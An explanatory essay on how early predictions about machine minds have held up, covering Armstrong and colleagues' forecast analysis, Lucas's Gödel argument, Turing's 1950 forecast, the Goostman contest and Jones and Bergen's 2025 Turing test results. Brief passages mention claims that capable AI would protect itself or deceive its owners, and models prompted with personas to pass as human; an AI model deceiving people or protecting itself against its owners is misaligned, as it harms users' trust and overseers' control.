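# Claims about machine minds made before the machines existed, and how early predictions about AI have held up

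## Why claims about machines that do not yet exist are hard to check

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things people do by thinking, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem, recognising a face or planning a journey. People were arguing about such machines long before any existed. In 1950, when a computer filled a room, the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted how well one would pass for a human in typed conversation by the end of the century. Over the following decades, researchers promised machines as clever as people within a generation. Philosophers answered that no machine could think, or that one which seemed to think would understand nothing. A smaller group warned that a capable enough machine would be dangerous. Almost none of them could point to a machine of the kind they described.

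Some of those machines, or things much like them, now exist, so some of the old claims can now be checked. Checking them fairly is hard because many gave no date, and the people who made them seldom said what would prove them wrong.

In early claims about machine minds, the word "machine" could mean two different things. A computer handles only symbols or text, while a robot also senses the physical world and acts on it. A claim can be true of one and false of the other. Some critics of the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment hold that words get their meaning from contact with the things they name. If they are right, a computer that has only ever handled text has a problem that a robot might avoid. Evidence about one kind of machine may also not apply to the other, since a program can win at chess without showing whether a robot could pick up the pieces.

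### The argument from lack of experience

There is a general worry about all such claims, and it makes a short argument:

1. A claim about a kind of mind has support only if it rests on observed minds of that kind, or on a theory that people have tested on them.
2. Nobody has observed a mind of the kind in question, because nobody has built one.
3. So the claim has no support.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and it applies equally to the optimist who expects thinking machines in twenty years, the sceptic who thinks they will never exist, and the person who expects them to be dangerous. But people tend to use the argument only against the side they already disagree with.

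*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), the fullest analysis of famous AI forecasts, makes a milder version of this claim. It argues that when a machine does not exist and nobody has detailed plans for it, there is little opportunity for the usual cycle of hypothesis, prediction and test. It infers that predictions about AI are more uncertain than those of even the "softest" sciences. This conclusion is much weaker than "no support" and should be preferred to it.

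Premise 1 of the stronger argument rules out too much. The law of conservation of energy, an example from the same paper, implies that every perpetual-motion machine will fail, including those nobody has designed yet. The evidence for the law comes from other things, but the law applies to unbuilt machines too. Premise 1 should therefore be weakened to say that a theory can support a claim about a new kind of thing if people have tested it on things that are similar in the respects that matter. Premise 2 then has to become the much bolder claim that nothing relevantly similar exists. At least three things might be similar enough, and each has both helped and misled people.

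People and animals were the only minds that anyone had studied before AI, so most talk about machine minds starts from them. The comparison shows that at least one arrangement of matter can think, since a brain is a physical thing and it thinks. It is a much worse guide to which abilities will come easily to machines. In the 1950s computers were already doing mathematics that had required highly skilled people. Understanding an English sentence proved much harder, though there had seemed no reason to suspect that it would. Abstract reasoning turned out to need rather little computation, while seeing and moving, which people do without effort, need an enormous amount. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that human concepts are a very poor guide to the time and effort that building an AI will take. More fundamentally,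 an analogy holds only where the two cases share whatever produces the property in question. Pain might depend on having nerves, or only on having the right organisation, and comparing machines with people cannot settle which.

A mathematical proof covers every machine that meets its definitions, including machines not yet built, but it usually covers less than it appears to. Armstrong and colleagues discuss Bruce Edmonds, who used the "No Free Lunch" theorems to show that there can be no universal intelligence, meaning one that outperforms all others in every circumstance. This result does not rule out a program that does better than any human in any situation a human will ever encounter, and such a program would be enough to realize most people's hopes and fears about AI.

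More recently, *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gave a short proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition of the system as smarter than any person. The inference from predicting decisions to being as smart is open to doubt, because someone might predict a decision by running a copy of the program, which takes no great intelligence. Even if the proof is sound, it covers only exact actions and leaves open the outcomes, which are what most people want to know about. Yampolskiy allows that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and quotes two writers who thought that people could say a fair amount about a world with such machines. The philosopher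 Nick Bostrom proposed working from the values of whoever builds them, and the physicist Michael Nielsen proposed starting with what the laws of physics exclude.

Simpler machines that already exist are the closest available substitute for experience with future ones. Yampolskiy uses them as evidence too, and this part of his case is arguably stronger than the proof. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not know which move it would choose on each turn, but they could predict that it would try to win. Predicting a system's aims is therefore different from predicting its moves, a distinction that is easy to miss without a real system to observe.

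The risk lies in extrapolating from simple machines to advanced ones. Some of the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave AI its name, had built working computers or programming languages, so they knew first-hand what the machines of the day could do. On that basis, they hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. But they had very little evidence about how fast the difficulty would grow. The IBM 701, one of the machines of the day, had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected intelligence from a comparable machine was also assuming, as Armstrong and colleagues note, that most of the human brain's processing is wasted.

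So the argument fails as stated, but part of it holds. Support for a claim about an unbuilt machine comes from brains, theorems or earlier machines, and it is only as strong as the machine's resemblance to what the evidence describes. Most people who made such claims gave no argument for that resemblance. Premise 2 also stops being true once someone builds the machine.

### What could count against a claim

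The first step in checking a claim is to ask whether any possible observation would conflict with it. If one would, the claim is what the philosopher Karl Popper called falsifiable. Armstrong and colleagues count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, whether or not it has a date, because someone who believes it should expect to see different things from someone who does not. Under this definition, "If X happens, Y will follow" and "nobody will ever do X" are both predictions.

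They then sort predictions by form, into dated milestones, conditional scenarios, plans, and general statements about the field. Sorting claims by what could count against them is more useful for checking, and it brings in some claims that are not predictions.

A timeline forecast gives a milestone and a date, and it is wrong if the date passes without the milestone. Forecasts of this kind are the easiest claims about future machines to check, but even they can be hard to judge. One example in the 2014 paper is a 2011 forecast that AIs would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade. That decade is over, and if "replacing" means that laboratories no longer need scientists, the forecast failed. But a determined defender could point to some piece of some scientist's work and call it a success. Another author predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, and a reader would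 have to study his paper carefully to learn what would qualify as one. The remedy is to fix in advance the criteria for deciding whether the event has happened, which forecasters call resolution.

Capability claims, which say what a kind of machine can or cannot do, are easier to refute when they are negative. A single machine that does the task refutes "No machine will ever do this." Similarly, a Boeing engineer is said to have claimed that there would never be a bigger plane than the 247, an airliner for ten people, and the first bigger plane proved him wrong. Failures never conclusively refute "Machines will be able to do this." Sixty years of them make the claim look bad, but a machine might still succeed in the sixty-first. Sceptics who say "never" therefore take the larger risk and deserve some credit for it, provided they accept the result. Often they instead object that the machine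 did the task in the wrong way. Agreeing beforehand on an operational test, an observable procedure that stands in for the vague question, is meant to prevent this. Turing's imitation game is the famous example.

Behavioural claims concern what an AI system would tend to do once it was capable enough, such as protect itself or deceive its owners. Because these claims describe a tendency, one well-behaved machine does not refute them, and a fair test needs to count how often the behaviour occurs across many systems. If a claim does not specify how capable is "capable enough", a person who believes it can also answer every well-behaved machine with "not capable enough yet". The claim becomes a prediction only when it names the level of capability. Until then it is closer to a warning, which may be worth hearing but which no observation so far could refute.

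Other claims concern the nature of a machine's mind. They hold that a machine would, or would not, really think, understand or feel, regardless of how it performed, so its performance cannot be evidence for or against them. A machine could converse perfectly for a century without refuting the claim that it understands nothing. A flaw in the reasoning behind such a claim could count against it, and so could a well-tested theory of what understanding is, but nobody yet has such a theory.

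These claims can be meaningful even if nobody can check them. Nobody can check whether the last dinosaur was hungry when it died, yet everybody understands the claim, and it is either true or false. Whether a machine feels pain looks like a similar question, except that the answer may matter a good deal. The logical positivists, a group of philosophers in the 1920s and 1930s, held roughly that a statement has no factual meaning if no experience could confirm or refute it. Few philosophers accept that today, and Armstrong and colleagues say that their insistence on falsifiable statements is a choice of focus and does not rest on the positivist view. People are also bad at predicting what will remain impossible to check. Nobody could inspect the far side of the Moon until a Soviet probe photographed it in 1959.

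### Getting a prediction out of an argument

Much of the philosophical writing on AI makes no explicit predictions. Armstrong and colleagues think that one can often still extract a testable statement from the argument or, failing that, from the intuition that makes the argument attractive. The procedure is to find the most reasonable falsifiable version of what the author seems to believe, make the hidden assumptions explicit, and only then consider whether the claim is true.

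One example is *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), by the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas. Lucas argues against mechanism, the view that a mind is a kind of machine, using a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier. The theorem is about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them. For any consistent formal system that can handle simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a formula that amounts to "this formula cannot be proved in this system". If the system could prove the formula, the formula would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood, which, according to Lucas, a consistent system cannot do. So the system cannot prove the formula, and since that is what the formula asserts, the formula is true.

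Lucas then argues that every machine is a physical instance of a formal system. Because a machine has a finite number of parts, it has a definite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, which anyone with enough paper could write down as rules and axioms. The statements that the machine can produce as true would be the theorems of that system. There is therefore a truth that the machine cannot produce, but that a person outside the system can see is true by following Gödel's reasoning. An engineer who adds the missing formula to the machine creates a different machine, which has a new formula that it cannot produce. Lucas concludes that no machine is an adequate model of a mind.

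Armstrong and colleagues say that Lucas argues AI is impossible, but that it is unclear how to test this conclusion because it sets no limit on how well a machine might perform. They suggest the intuition behind it is that sentences like Gödel's pose real problems for anyone building an AI, and they derive a weaker, empirical prediction from that intuition: "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs".

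They also find that Lucas tacitly assumes a real program running on a real computer is more like an ideal reasoner, one that instantly knows everything its axioms imply, than like a human being. Humans contradict themselves all the time and carry on. In *The Gödelian Argument*, Lucas (2003) restates his reply that an inconsistent machine will assert anything, while minds are selective about what they assert, so such a machine is not a plausible model of a mind. This is a fair answer for standard logic, where a single contradiction lets one derive every statement. It is weaker against existing systems of logic in which a contradiction does not have that effect. Identifying the assumption at least gives the two sides something definite to disagree about.

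The extracted prediction differs considerably from anything Lucas said. In 1961 he wrote that people could, or one day would, build machines to simulate any desired piece of mind-like behaviour, but he argued that no single machine could simulate *every* piece. He expected machines to outdo human minds in many things, and he called the question that would stump them "a rather niggling, even trivial, question". He was therefore not forecasting that this weakness would give engineers trouble. If advanced AI systems handle self-reference without difficulty, that would refute the extracted prediction but not Lucas's argument, and if they stumble over it constantly, that would give his argument very little support.

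Lucas did not quite claim that AI is impossible. In the later paper, he said that his original article had allowed for something made of silicon with a mind of its own. He said he had offered a schema for refuting one proposed machine at a time, rather than a single conclusive proof, and complained that most critics had attacked arguments he had never put forward.

Some readers doubted that Lucas's kind of argument could settle anything. *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas's paper of the same title, disputed his conclusion without defending mechanism. It argued that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" was the wrong tool for the question.

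Armstrong and colleagues accept that authors may disown the predictions extracted from their work, and they warn against using the method to overstate an argument one dislikes or understate one that one favours. Even so, to find a testable statement near Lucas's argument, they had to change its subject from whether minds are machines to what will cause difficulty in building one. The resulting prediction is also rather vague by their own standard, since nobody has said how much difficulty would amount to "a problem". Extraction is still worth doing, because it is often the only way to connect a philosophical argument to actual machines. But the outcome reflects on the extracted prediction and whatever assumption went into it, and should count for or against the original author only if he would have accepted the prediction as a test.

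### Experts without feedback

When there is little direct evidence, people turn to experts, who in this field have been computer scientists, philosophers and some physicists. Whether that is sensible depends more on what the experts are judging than on how clever they are. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) tries to explain a conflict between two bodies of research. Psychologists who studied decisions kept finding that experts made flawed ones, while cognitive scientists kept finding that experts were better than novices at nearly everything. Shanteau's explanation was that the two groups had studied different occupations. The decision researchers had mostly picked experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while the cognitive scientists had picked experts on things that stay constant, such as physicists. He argued that competence depends on the task having the right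 characteristics, as well as on the expert's knowledge, psychological traits, cognitive skill and decision strategies.

Armstrong and colleagues reproduce a list of the conditions under which experts perform well or badly. Experts do well when the task repeats, when the problem is fairly predictable and can be broken into parts, when objective analysis is available, and when they get feedback. They do badly when the task is unique, when they are judging behaviour or something that keeps changing, and when they disagree about what they are looking at. Almost all the conditions that apply to AI forecasts are unfavourable. For forecasts that give a date, Armstrong and colleagues find only one clearly favourable condition, that everybody expects some errors.

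Feedback probably matters most. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience makes someone an expert only if it brings immediate and accurate feedback, which it can do only if the task is predictable. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on much the same test in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), though they came from rival schools, one impressed by the failures of intuition and the other by its successes. They concluded that trust in an expert's intuition should depend on how predictable the environment is and what chance the expert has had to learn its regularities.

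People who make claims about future machines get little or no feedback on whether they are right. A chess player finds out within minutes whether a move was a mistake, and does so thousands of times. Someone who forecast in 1960 what machines would do in 1985 had to wait twenty-five years for a single result, and the question would never come up again in the same form. A philosopher who claims that no machine could ever understand never finds out whether the claim is true.

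This also explains how people who were clearly experts could be so wrong. The Dartmouth organisers had plenty of feedback about programming computers and were no doubt very good at judging whether a program would run. But they had no feedback about how long it takes to get a machine to use language, because nobody had ever done it. Their skill at programming made their guesses about language seem more credible, quite possibly even to themselves. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise moving the problem towards the favourable side of the list by breaking the forecast into parts, preferring an explicit model to a hunch, and looking for a near-term consequence that can be checked. This is good advice, though few of the people who made famous claims about AI before 2000 followed it.

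### Judging after the fact

Hindsight bias also makes it hard to judge old predictions fairly. People who know how things turned out tend to think that the outcome was almost inevitable and that people at the time should have seen it coming. The bias affects memory as well, and people whose forecasts failed often come to remember having been right. For this reason, Armstrong and colleagues insist on judging a prediction by its original wording and ignoring the author's later clarifications.

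Lucas's statement, decades later, of what he had meant in 1961 is, like anyone's, weak evidence on its own. The stronger evidence that his critics misread him is in the 1961 text, where he had already conceded that a machine could simulate any piece of behaviour.

Hindsight makes failed forecasts look sillier than they were and successful ones look more obvious. Armstrong and colleagues argue that in 1955 there were no solid grounds for saying that the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal were beyond a computer, and that the proposal reads as careful, well-organised work by the people best placed to know. Its fault was a lack of qualifiers. When a forecast succeeds, a forecaster who took a real risk may get too little credit, or a friendly reader may find in a vague sentence the exact thing that later happened. A judge therefore has to ask separately whether a claim was true and whether it was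 reasonable on the evidence of its day, because the answers often differ.

The verdict on a prediction also depends on when someone judges it. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues wrote that the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal, including the use of language, had still not been successfully completed. Within ten years millions of people were holding conversations with language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. The proposal's hope of a breakthrough in one summer is still wrong, but the 2014 remark about language would now need a good deal of qualification.

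## Turing's 1950 forecast and its test

Turing's forecast is five years older than the Dartmouth proposal and much easier to check. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) gives a date, a size of computer, a length of conversation and a rate of success, and describes an experiment to test the forecast. Researchers have since run something close to that experiment, but people still disagree about how the forecast turned out. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing what Turing expected by 2000 with what he thought a machine would have to do to succeed.

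### The imitation game

Turing began with the question "can machines think?" To answer it, he would have needed definitions of "machine" and "think", and if he took them from ordinary usage, an opinion poll would settle the question. He thought that absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

The game is first played without a machine. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and asks questions to work out which is the man. Everyone types, so the interrogator can't hear their voices. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, and if asked about his hair he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the interrogator, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can type the same thing. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing's new question is whether, over many rounds, the interrogator will guess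 wrong as often as before.

Some readers have concluded that the machine has to pass for a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's paper in a 2004 collection, thinks this unlikely, because later in the paper Turing has a man play the other part. On Copeland's reading, the rounds with a man and a woman set the score that the machine has to match.

Turing liked the arrangement because it separates physical abilities from intellectual ones. The machine's appearance does not count against it, and the interrogator can bring up almost any subject. In his sample exchange, the unseen player declines to write a sonnet, solves a small chess problem, and takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764. Its answer, 105,621, is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since perfect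 accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

He also raised the objection that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person and lose his game for that reason. He called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. So a machine's failure at the game would not show that it cannot think. Copeland infers that Turing was offering a criterion of thinking rather than a definition, since success might be enough to show thinking without being necessary for it.

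### What Turing forecast, and on what grounds

Turing believed that by about 2000 people would be able to program a computer to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. The computer would need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes.

An interrogator who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so Turing was forecasting that interrogators would still do better than chance, but not by much. His standard for success was the error rate in the game between the man and the woman, which he did not estimate. He never said that a 30 per cent error rate would count as success.

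Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that "one will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to ...". He considered the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss, so this was a forecast about how people would talk, and it could come true even if no machine thought.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and said that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. He did roughly calculate how much storage a machine would need. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end and supposed that only a small fraction served the higher kinds of thinking, so he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹, about half of what he reckoned the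 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained. The Manchester computer he was using held about 165,000, but he thought 10⁷ was already practicable. Speed was no obstacle, because electronic parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

The remaining task was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace could produce the full billion digits in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. His calculation suggests that the task could be finished, but it doesn't determine the date, because 120 programmers could do the same work in twenty-five years.

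### Generalising from the machines one has seen

Turing spent nearly half the paper on objections. In one group, which he called "arguments from various disabilities", the objector grants that machines can do many things but claims that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, using words properly and doing something really new.

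People seldom gave reasons for these claims, but Turing suggested where they came from. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime. They are ugly, and each does one narrow job and is useless for a slightly different one. The person concludes, mostly without noticing, that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He argued that the sample was misleading because many of these limitations went with very small storage, and until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare.

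The same objection applies to optimists, who were also generalising from a handful of early machines. It applies only partly to Turing, because he also had a mathematical result. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states, including machines nobody has built. So if any machine of that kind can play the imitation game well, a suitably programmed computer can too. But the result does not show how hard the program would be to write. Turing estimated that from his own working pace and a guess about the brain, which is about as small a sample as the sceptics had. His objection therefore weakens the case for his date but leaves his claim about what is possible more or less intact.

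Turing's explanation of the sceptics' mistake was also incomplete, because lack of storage was only one of several limitations on early machines. Around 2000 an ordinary home computer had roughly the storage he had asked for, but it still could not hold a conversation.

### The more cautious forecast of 1952

Turing returned to the subject in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion with the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the mathematician Max Newman. In this version of the imitation game, a jury replaced the single interrogator, and the machine had to deceive a "considerable proportion" of the jurors. The jury had to judge many times, sometimes questioning a man instead of a machine.

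Turing also gave a much later date for a harder test. According to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he expected it to take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred". She calls it a myth that Turing predicted a pass around 2000, and the wording of his 1950 paper supports her. Misleading an average person three times in ten over five minutes is much easier than withstanding any question a jury can devise, so a forecast of 2000 for the first is consistent with one of 2052 or later for the second. Turing may also have become warier. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that a poor reception for the paper was making him "excessively cautious".

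### Eugene Goostman, 2014

In June 2014 the University of Reading held a Turing test contest at the Royal Society in London. The university announced in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a program had passed the test for the first time. Thirty judges tested five programs. In each test a judge typed for five minutes with a program and a human at the same time, and each judge did five tests, for a total of 300 conversations. The best program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and ten of the thirty judges took it for a human. The organisers had set the pass mark at more than 30 per cent. The contest blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* gives the program's earlier rates as 25 per cent in 2008 and 29.17 per cent in 2012.

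Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, disputed the claimed pass in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. He pointed out that the 30 per cent was Turing's guess about the year 2000, which the organisers had turned into a pass mark. He added that Turing hardly had in mind a chatbot that picks stock replies by keyword, and that by such a standard a program called PARRY had already passed in 1972, when 48 per cent of psychiatrists took it for a person with schizophrenia.

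Shanahan was right about the pass mark, which is enough by itself to refute the announcement. The margin was also thin, since the program would have scored exactly 30 per cent if it had deceived one fewer judge. His complaint that the boy's age and nationality bent the rules is weaker. Turing said in 1952 that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", and Proudfoot takes this to include posing as a foreigner. She too denies that Goostman passed.

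As a test of Turing's 1950 forecast, the event deserves more respect than it got. The conversations lasted five minutes, and a third of the judges mistook the program for a human, as Turing had predicted, though about fourteen years later than he expected.

### Jones and Bergen, 2025

Eleven years later, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported a much better experiment, with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. An interrogator exchanged messages with a human and a machine side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. Both players tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. In an earlier study by the same researchers, interrogators met only one player at a time and judged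 GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time. Seeing both players at once should make the machine easier to identify, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person.

The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows fixed rules. ELIZA was there to check that interrogators were paying attention. Two of the language models played under two sets of instructions. The minimal version told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave some background. The "persona" version also told it to be an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang, left out full stops, usually answered in fewer than five words and did not know much about the world. Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose the machine as the human at these rates:

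| Machine | Both groups | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, minimal | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the human, and they say GPT-4.5 and Llama both passed by that standard when given the persona. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time, which means they noticed a difference between the two but drew the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-4.5 seems to have matched people's idea of a human better than the humans did.

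The persona doubled the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human. It resembles the teenage character that Goostman's makers had chosen, which gave their program an excuse for not knowing things. Jones and Bergen say that crediting whoever wrote the instructions, rather than the model, draws "a distinction without a difference", because ELIZA's behaviour also came from its programmers and engineers could train a model to behave like the persona by default. For Turing's forecast they are surely right, because he was predicting what people would be able to program a computer to do.

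The interrogators' questions were not very searching. The median game contained eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The most successful interrogators typed something bizarre or tried to get the model to ignore its instructions, but few did either.

Most later work has varied the test without repeating it. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues for longer conversations and for paying interrogators to get the answer right, and cites a series of ten tests in which the interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 nine times. Ten tests is a small sample, and Jones and Bergen's interrogators also identified GPT-4o easily when it had no persona. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and AI agents talked in groups, and the people could often pick out the agents, whose messages were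 on average more than three times as long as theirs. At least one of the agents ran on a small model, and Jones and Bergen's persona instructions suppressed long messages, so this result does not conflict with theirs. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's dialogues to test language models as judges, so it adds no new human verdicts.

The most serious dispute is whether Turing's test had a five-minute limit. Jones and Bergen describe five minutes as Turing's suggestion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* replies to all claims that a machine has passed that no reported test has met Turing's conditions, and notes that he set no time limit or number of rounds. The 1950 paper supports this, since it mentions five minutes only in the forecast. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that longer games and expert interrogators might give a different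 result.

### How the forecasts did

Turing's fifty-year forecast was between fourteen and twenty-five years too early. Jones and Bergen say that many people had tried to build a program that could pass and that none had succeeded, and Goostman was still at 25 per cent in 2008. Turing's figure of 70 per cent was first met in 2014 if one accepts the Reading contest, or in the 2020s if one requires a careful experiment. The forecast was still a reasonable guess in 1950, and he labelled it a conjecture.

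Turing was right about the capability by a wide margin. He forecast that interrogators would be correct no more than 70 per cent of the time, and against GPT-4.5 with its persona they were correct 27 per cent of the time. Even with minimal instructions, the same model met his threshold overall, though not among the undergraduates. But he seems to have set the threshold rather low, since ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, misled interrogators in 23 per cent of games, not far short of the 30 per cent he forecast. Some of them made a mistake that nobody could have made in 1966, judging it human because it was rude and they did not expect an AI to be rude.

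Turing's storage estimate looks much too small for the method that eventually worked. Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at one byte each take up more than three thousand times the storage he estimated, though a smaller program might also succeed. Turing also suspected that engineers would have to teach the machine because writing out its abilities by hand would take too long, and that prediction has held up better than his storage estimate.

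The 1952 forecast of "at least 100 years" is still unsettled, and it may turn out wrong in the opposite direction, by being too long. It was too long by more than a quarter of a century if a machine can already do as well as a person when interrogators may ask anything. But "no questions barred" may require hours with a determined expert, and nobody has yet shown that a machine can do that.

Turing's forecast about language failed as he worded it. People now talk about machines thinking, but they can still expect to be contradicted. In *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, the science writer Philip Ball describes a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, where the speakers agreed almost unanimously that the test means little. He also complains of a steady stream of executives and researchers who claim that language models think like humans, so at least half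 of the change Turing expected has happened. A meeting of invited experts is poor evidence of educated opinion in general. An opinion poll, which Turing ruled out as a way to answer his original question, would be the obvious way to measure it.

### Why the argument about thinking continues

Turing hoped that his game would replace the question of whether machines can think, but many people never accepted the replacement. In 1956 the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy imagined a machine that would play perfectly just by looking up replies in a table covering every possible conversation of a given length. Copeland answers that such a table is far too large to store or search in the real world, and that Turing claimed only that real machines which play well think. This is a good defence of the test as a practical guide. But the example still persuades many people that it matters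 how a machine produces its answers, which a transcript doesn't show. Searle later used a similar idea in his Chinese room argument that correct behaviour is not understanding, and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a stricter, robotic version of the test.

The 2025 results gave the test's doubters some new support. Interrogators mostly judged style and personality, and a player's ignorance of something was one of the better clues that it was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine is, and that this has diverged from intelligence as machines have improved. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same point at the Royal Society meeting, telling the audience that "Imitation is not the essence of intelligence".

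To people who wanted more evidence of thought than conversation, Turing replied that we have no direct access to anyone else's mind and rely on a "polite convention" that everyone thinks. He argued that anyone who refuses to extend this convention to a machine that talks equally well should, to be consistent, doubt other people too, and he expected most opponents to accept the test rather than do that. But we have reasons besides conversation to believe that other people have minds, since they have brains like ours and grew up much as we did. Those reasons don't apply to a language model that engineers trained on human writing and then told to act like a teenager. A person can therefore accept every number in Jones and Bergen's table and deny that GPT-4.5 thinks, without doubting that other people do.

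## The founders' forecasts, 1955 to 1970

Turing admitted in 1950 that he had no very convincing arguments for the date he predicted. The researchers who founded AI a few years later thought they had better evidence in a program that did work they regarded as intelligent. People who say that AI has always promised too much are usually thinking of the forecasts these researchers made between 1955 and 1970. Some of those forecasts were too optimistic. Others are hard to score because of their wording, and the man credited with one of the most quoted denied making it.

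### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology created the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. They designed the program to find proofs for theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. It belonged to what people now call symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit symbols and rules instead of having the machine learn from data.

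The program's simplest method was substitution. One of the five axioms is "if p or p, then p". Replacing p with "not-p" gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" can be written as "p implies not-p". The result is Theorem 2.01: if p implies not-p, then not-p. When substitution failed, the program looked for a known theorem that would yield the target theorem once some other statement was proved, and then tried to prove that statement. It searched selectively, so it could easily miss a proof that existed.

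In January 1956 Simon told a class that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. No computer could run the program yet, so Simon's wife, children and graduate students acted it out by hand. The program produced its first proof on a computer that August. In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon reported that it had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. When attempting each theorem, it could use all the earlier ones, including those it had failed to prove.

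For decades that figure rested on the programmers' word and some old printouts. Moews and Shrager (*Executable Archaeology*, 2026) repaired the program published in 1956 and ran it on a computer, most likely for the first time. It proved 40 of the 52 theorems. A version from 1963 found 33 correct proofs and two doubtful ones. They did not rerun the 1957 version, but these results make its reported 38 proofs easy to believe. All three versions failed to prove that "p or (q or r)" implies "(p or q) or r", which most people would consider obvious.

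The program also found a shorter proof of Theorem 2.85 than the one in the book. Simon wrote to Russell about his machine's "genuine 'discovery'". Russell's answer appears in *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas* (1991), a review of Simon's autobiography. He was delighted that machinery could now do *Principia*, and wished he and Whitehead had known before they "wasted ten years doing it by hand". His response was generous, since the program had handled only elementary theorems from one early chapter. Still, the founders now had real evidence that a machine could look for a proof and often find one, though the evidence came from a small subject with exact rules, where it is always clear whether a proof is finished.

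### The Dartmouth proposal

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote their proposal for the Dartmouth summer project in 1955, before the Logic Theorist existed. They based it on the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe everything about intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve kinds of problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They expected to make a significant advance on "one or more" of these problems in a summer.

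Read literally, this forecast is modest. Newell and Simon came to Dartmouth with a program, not yet fully running, that solved a kind of problem previously reserved for humans. A generous judge could therefore call the forecast half right, although they had made the advance elsewhere. McCarthy was less generous, saying at a conference in 2006 that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". Muehlhauser (2016) cites the remark in a study tracing early AI forecasts to their original sources, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder.

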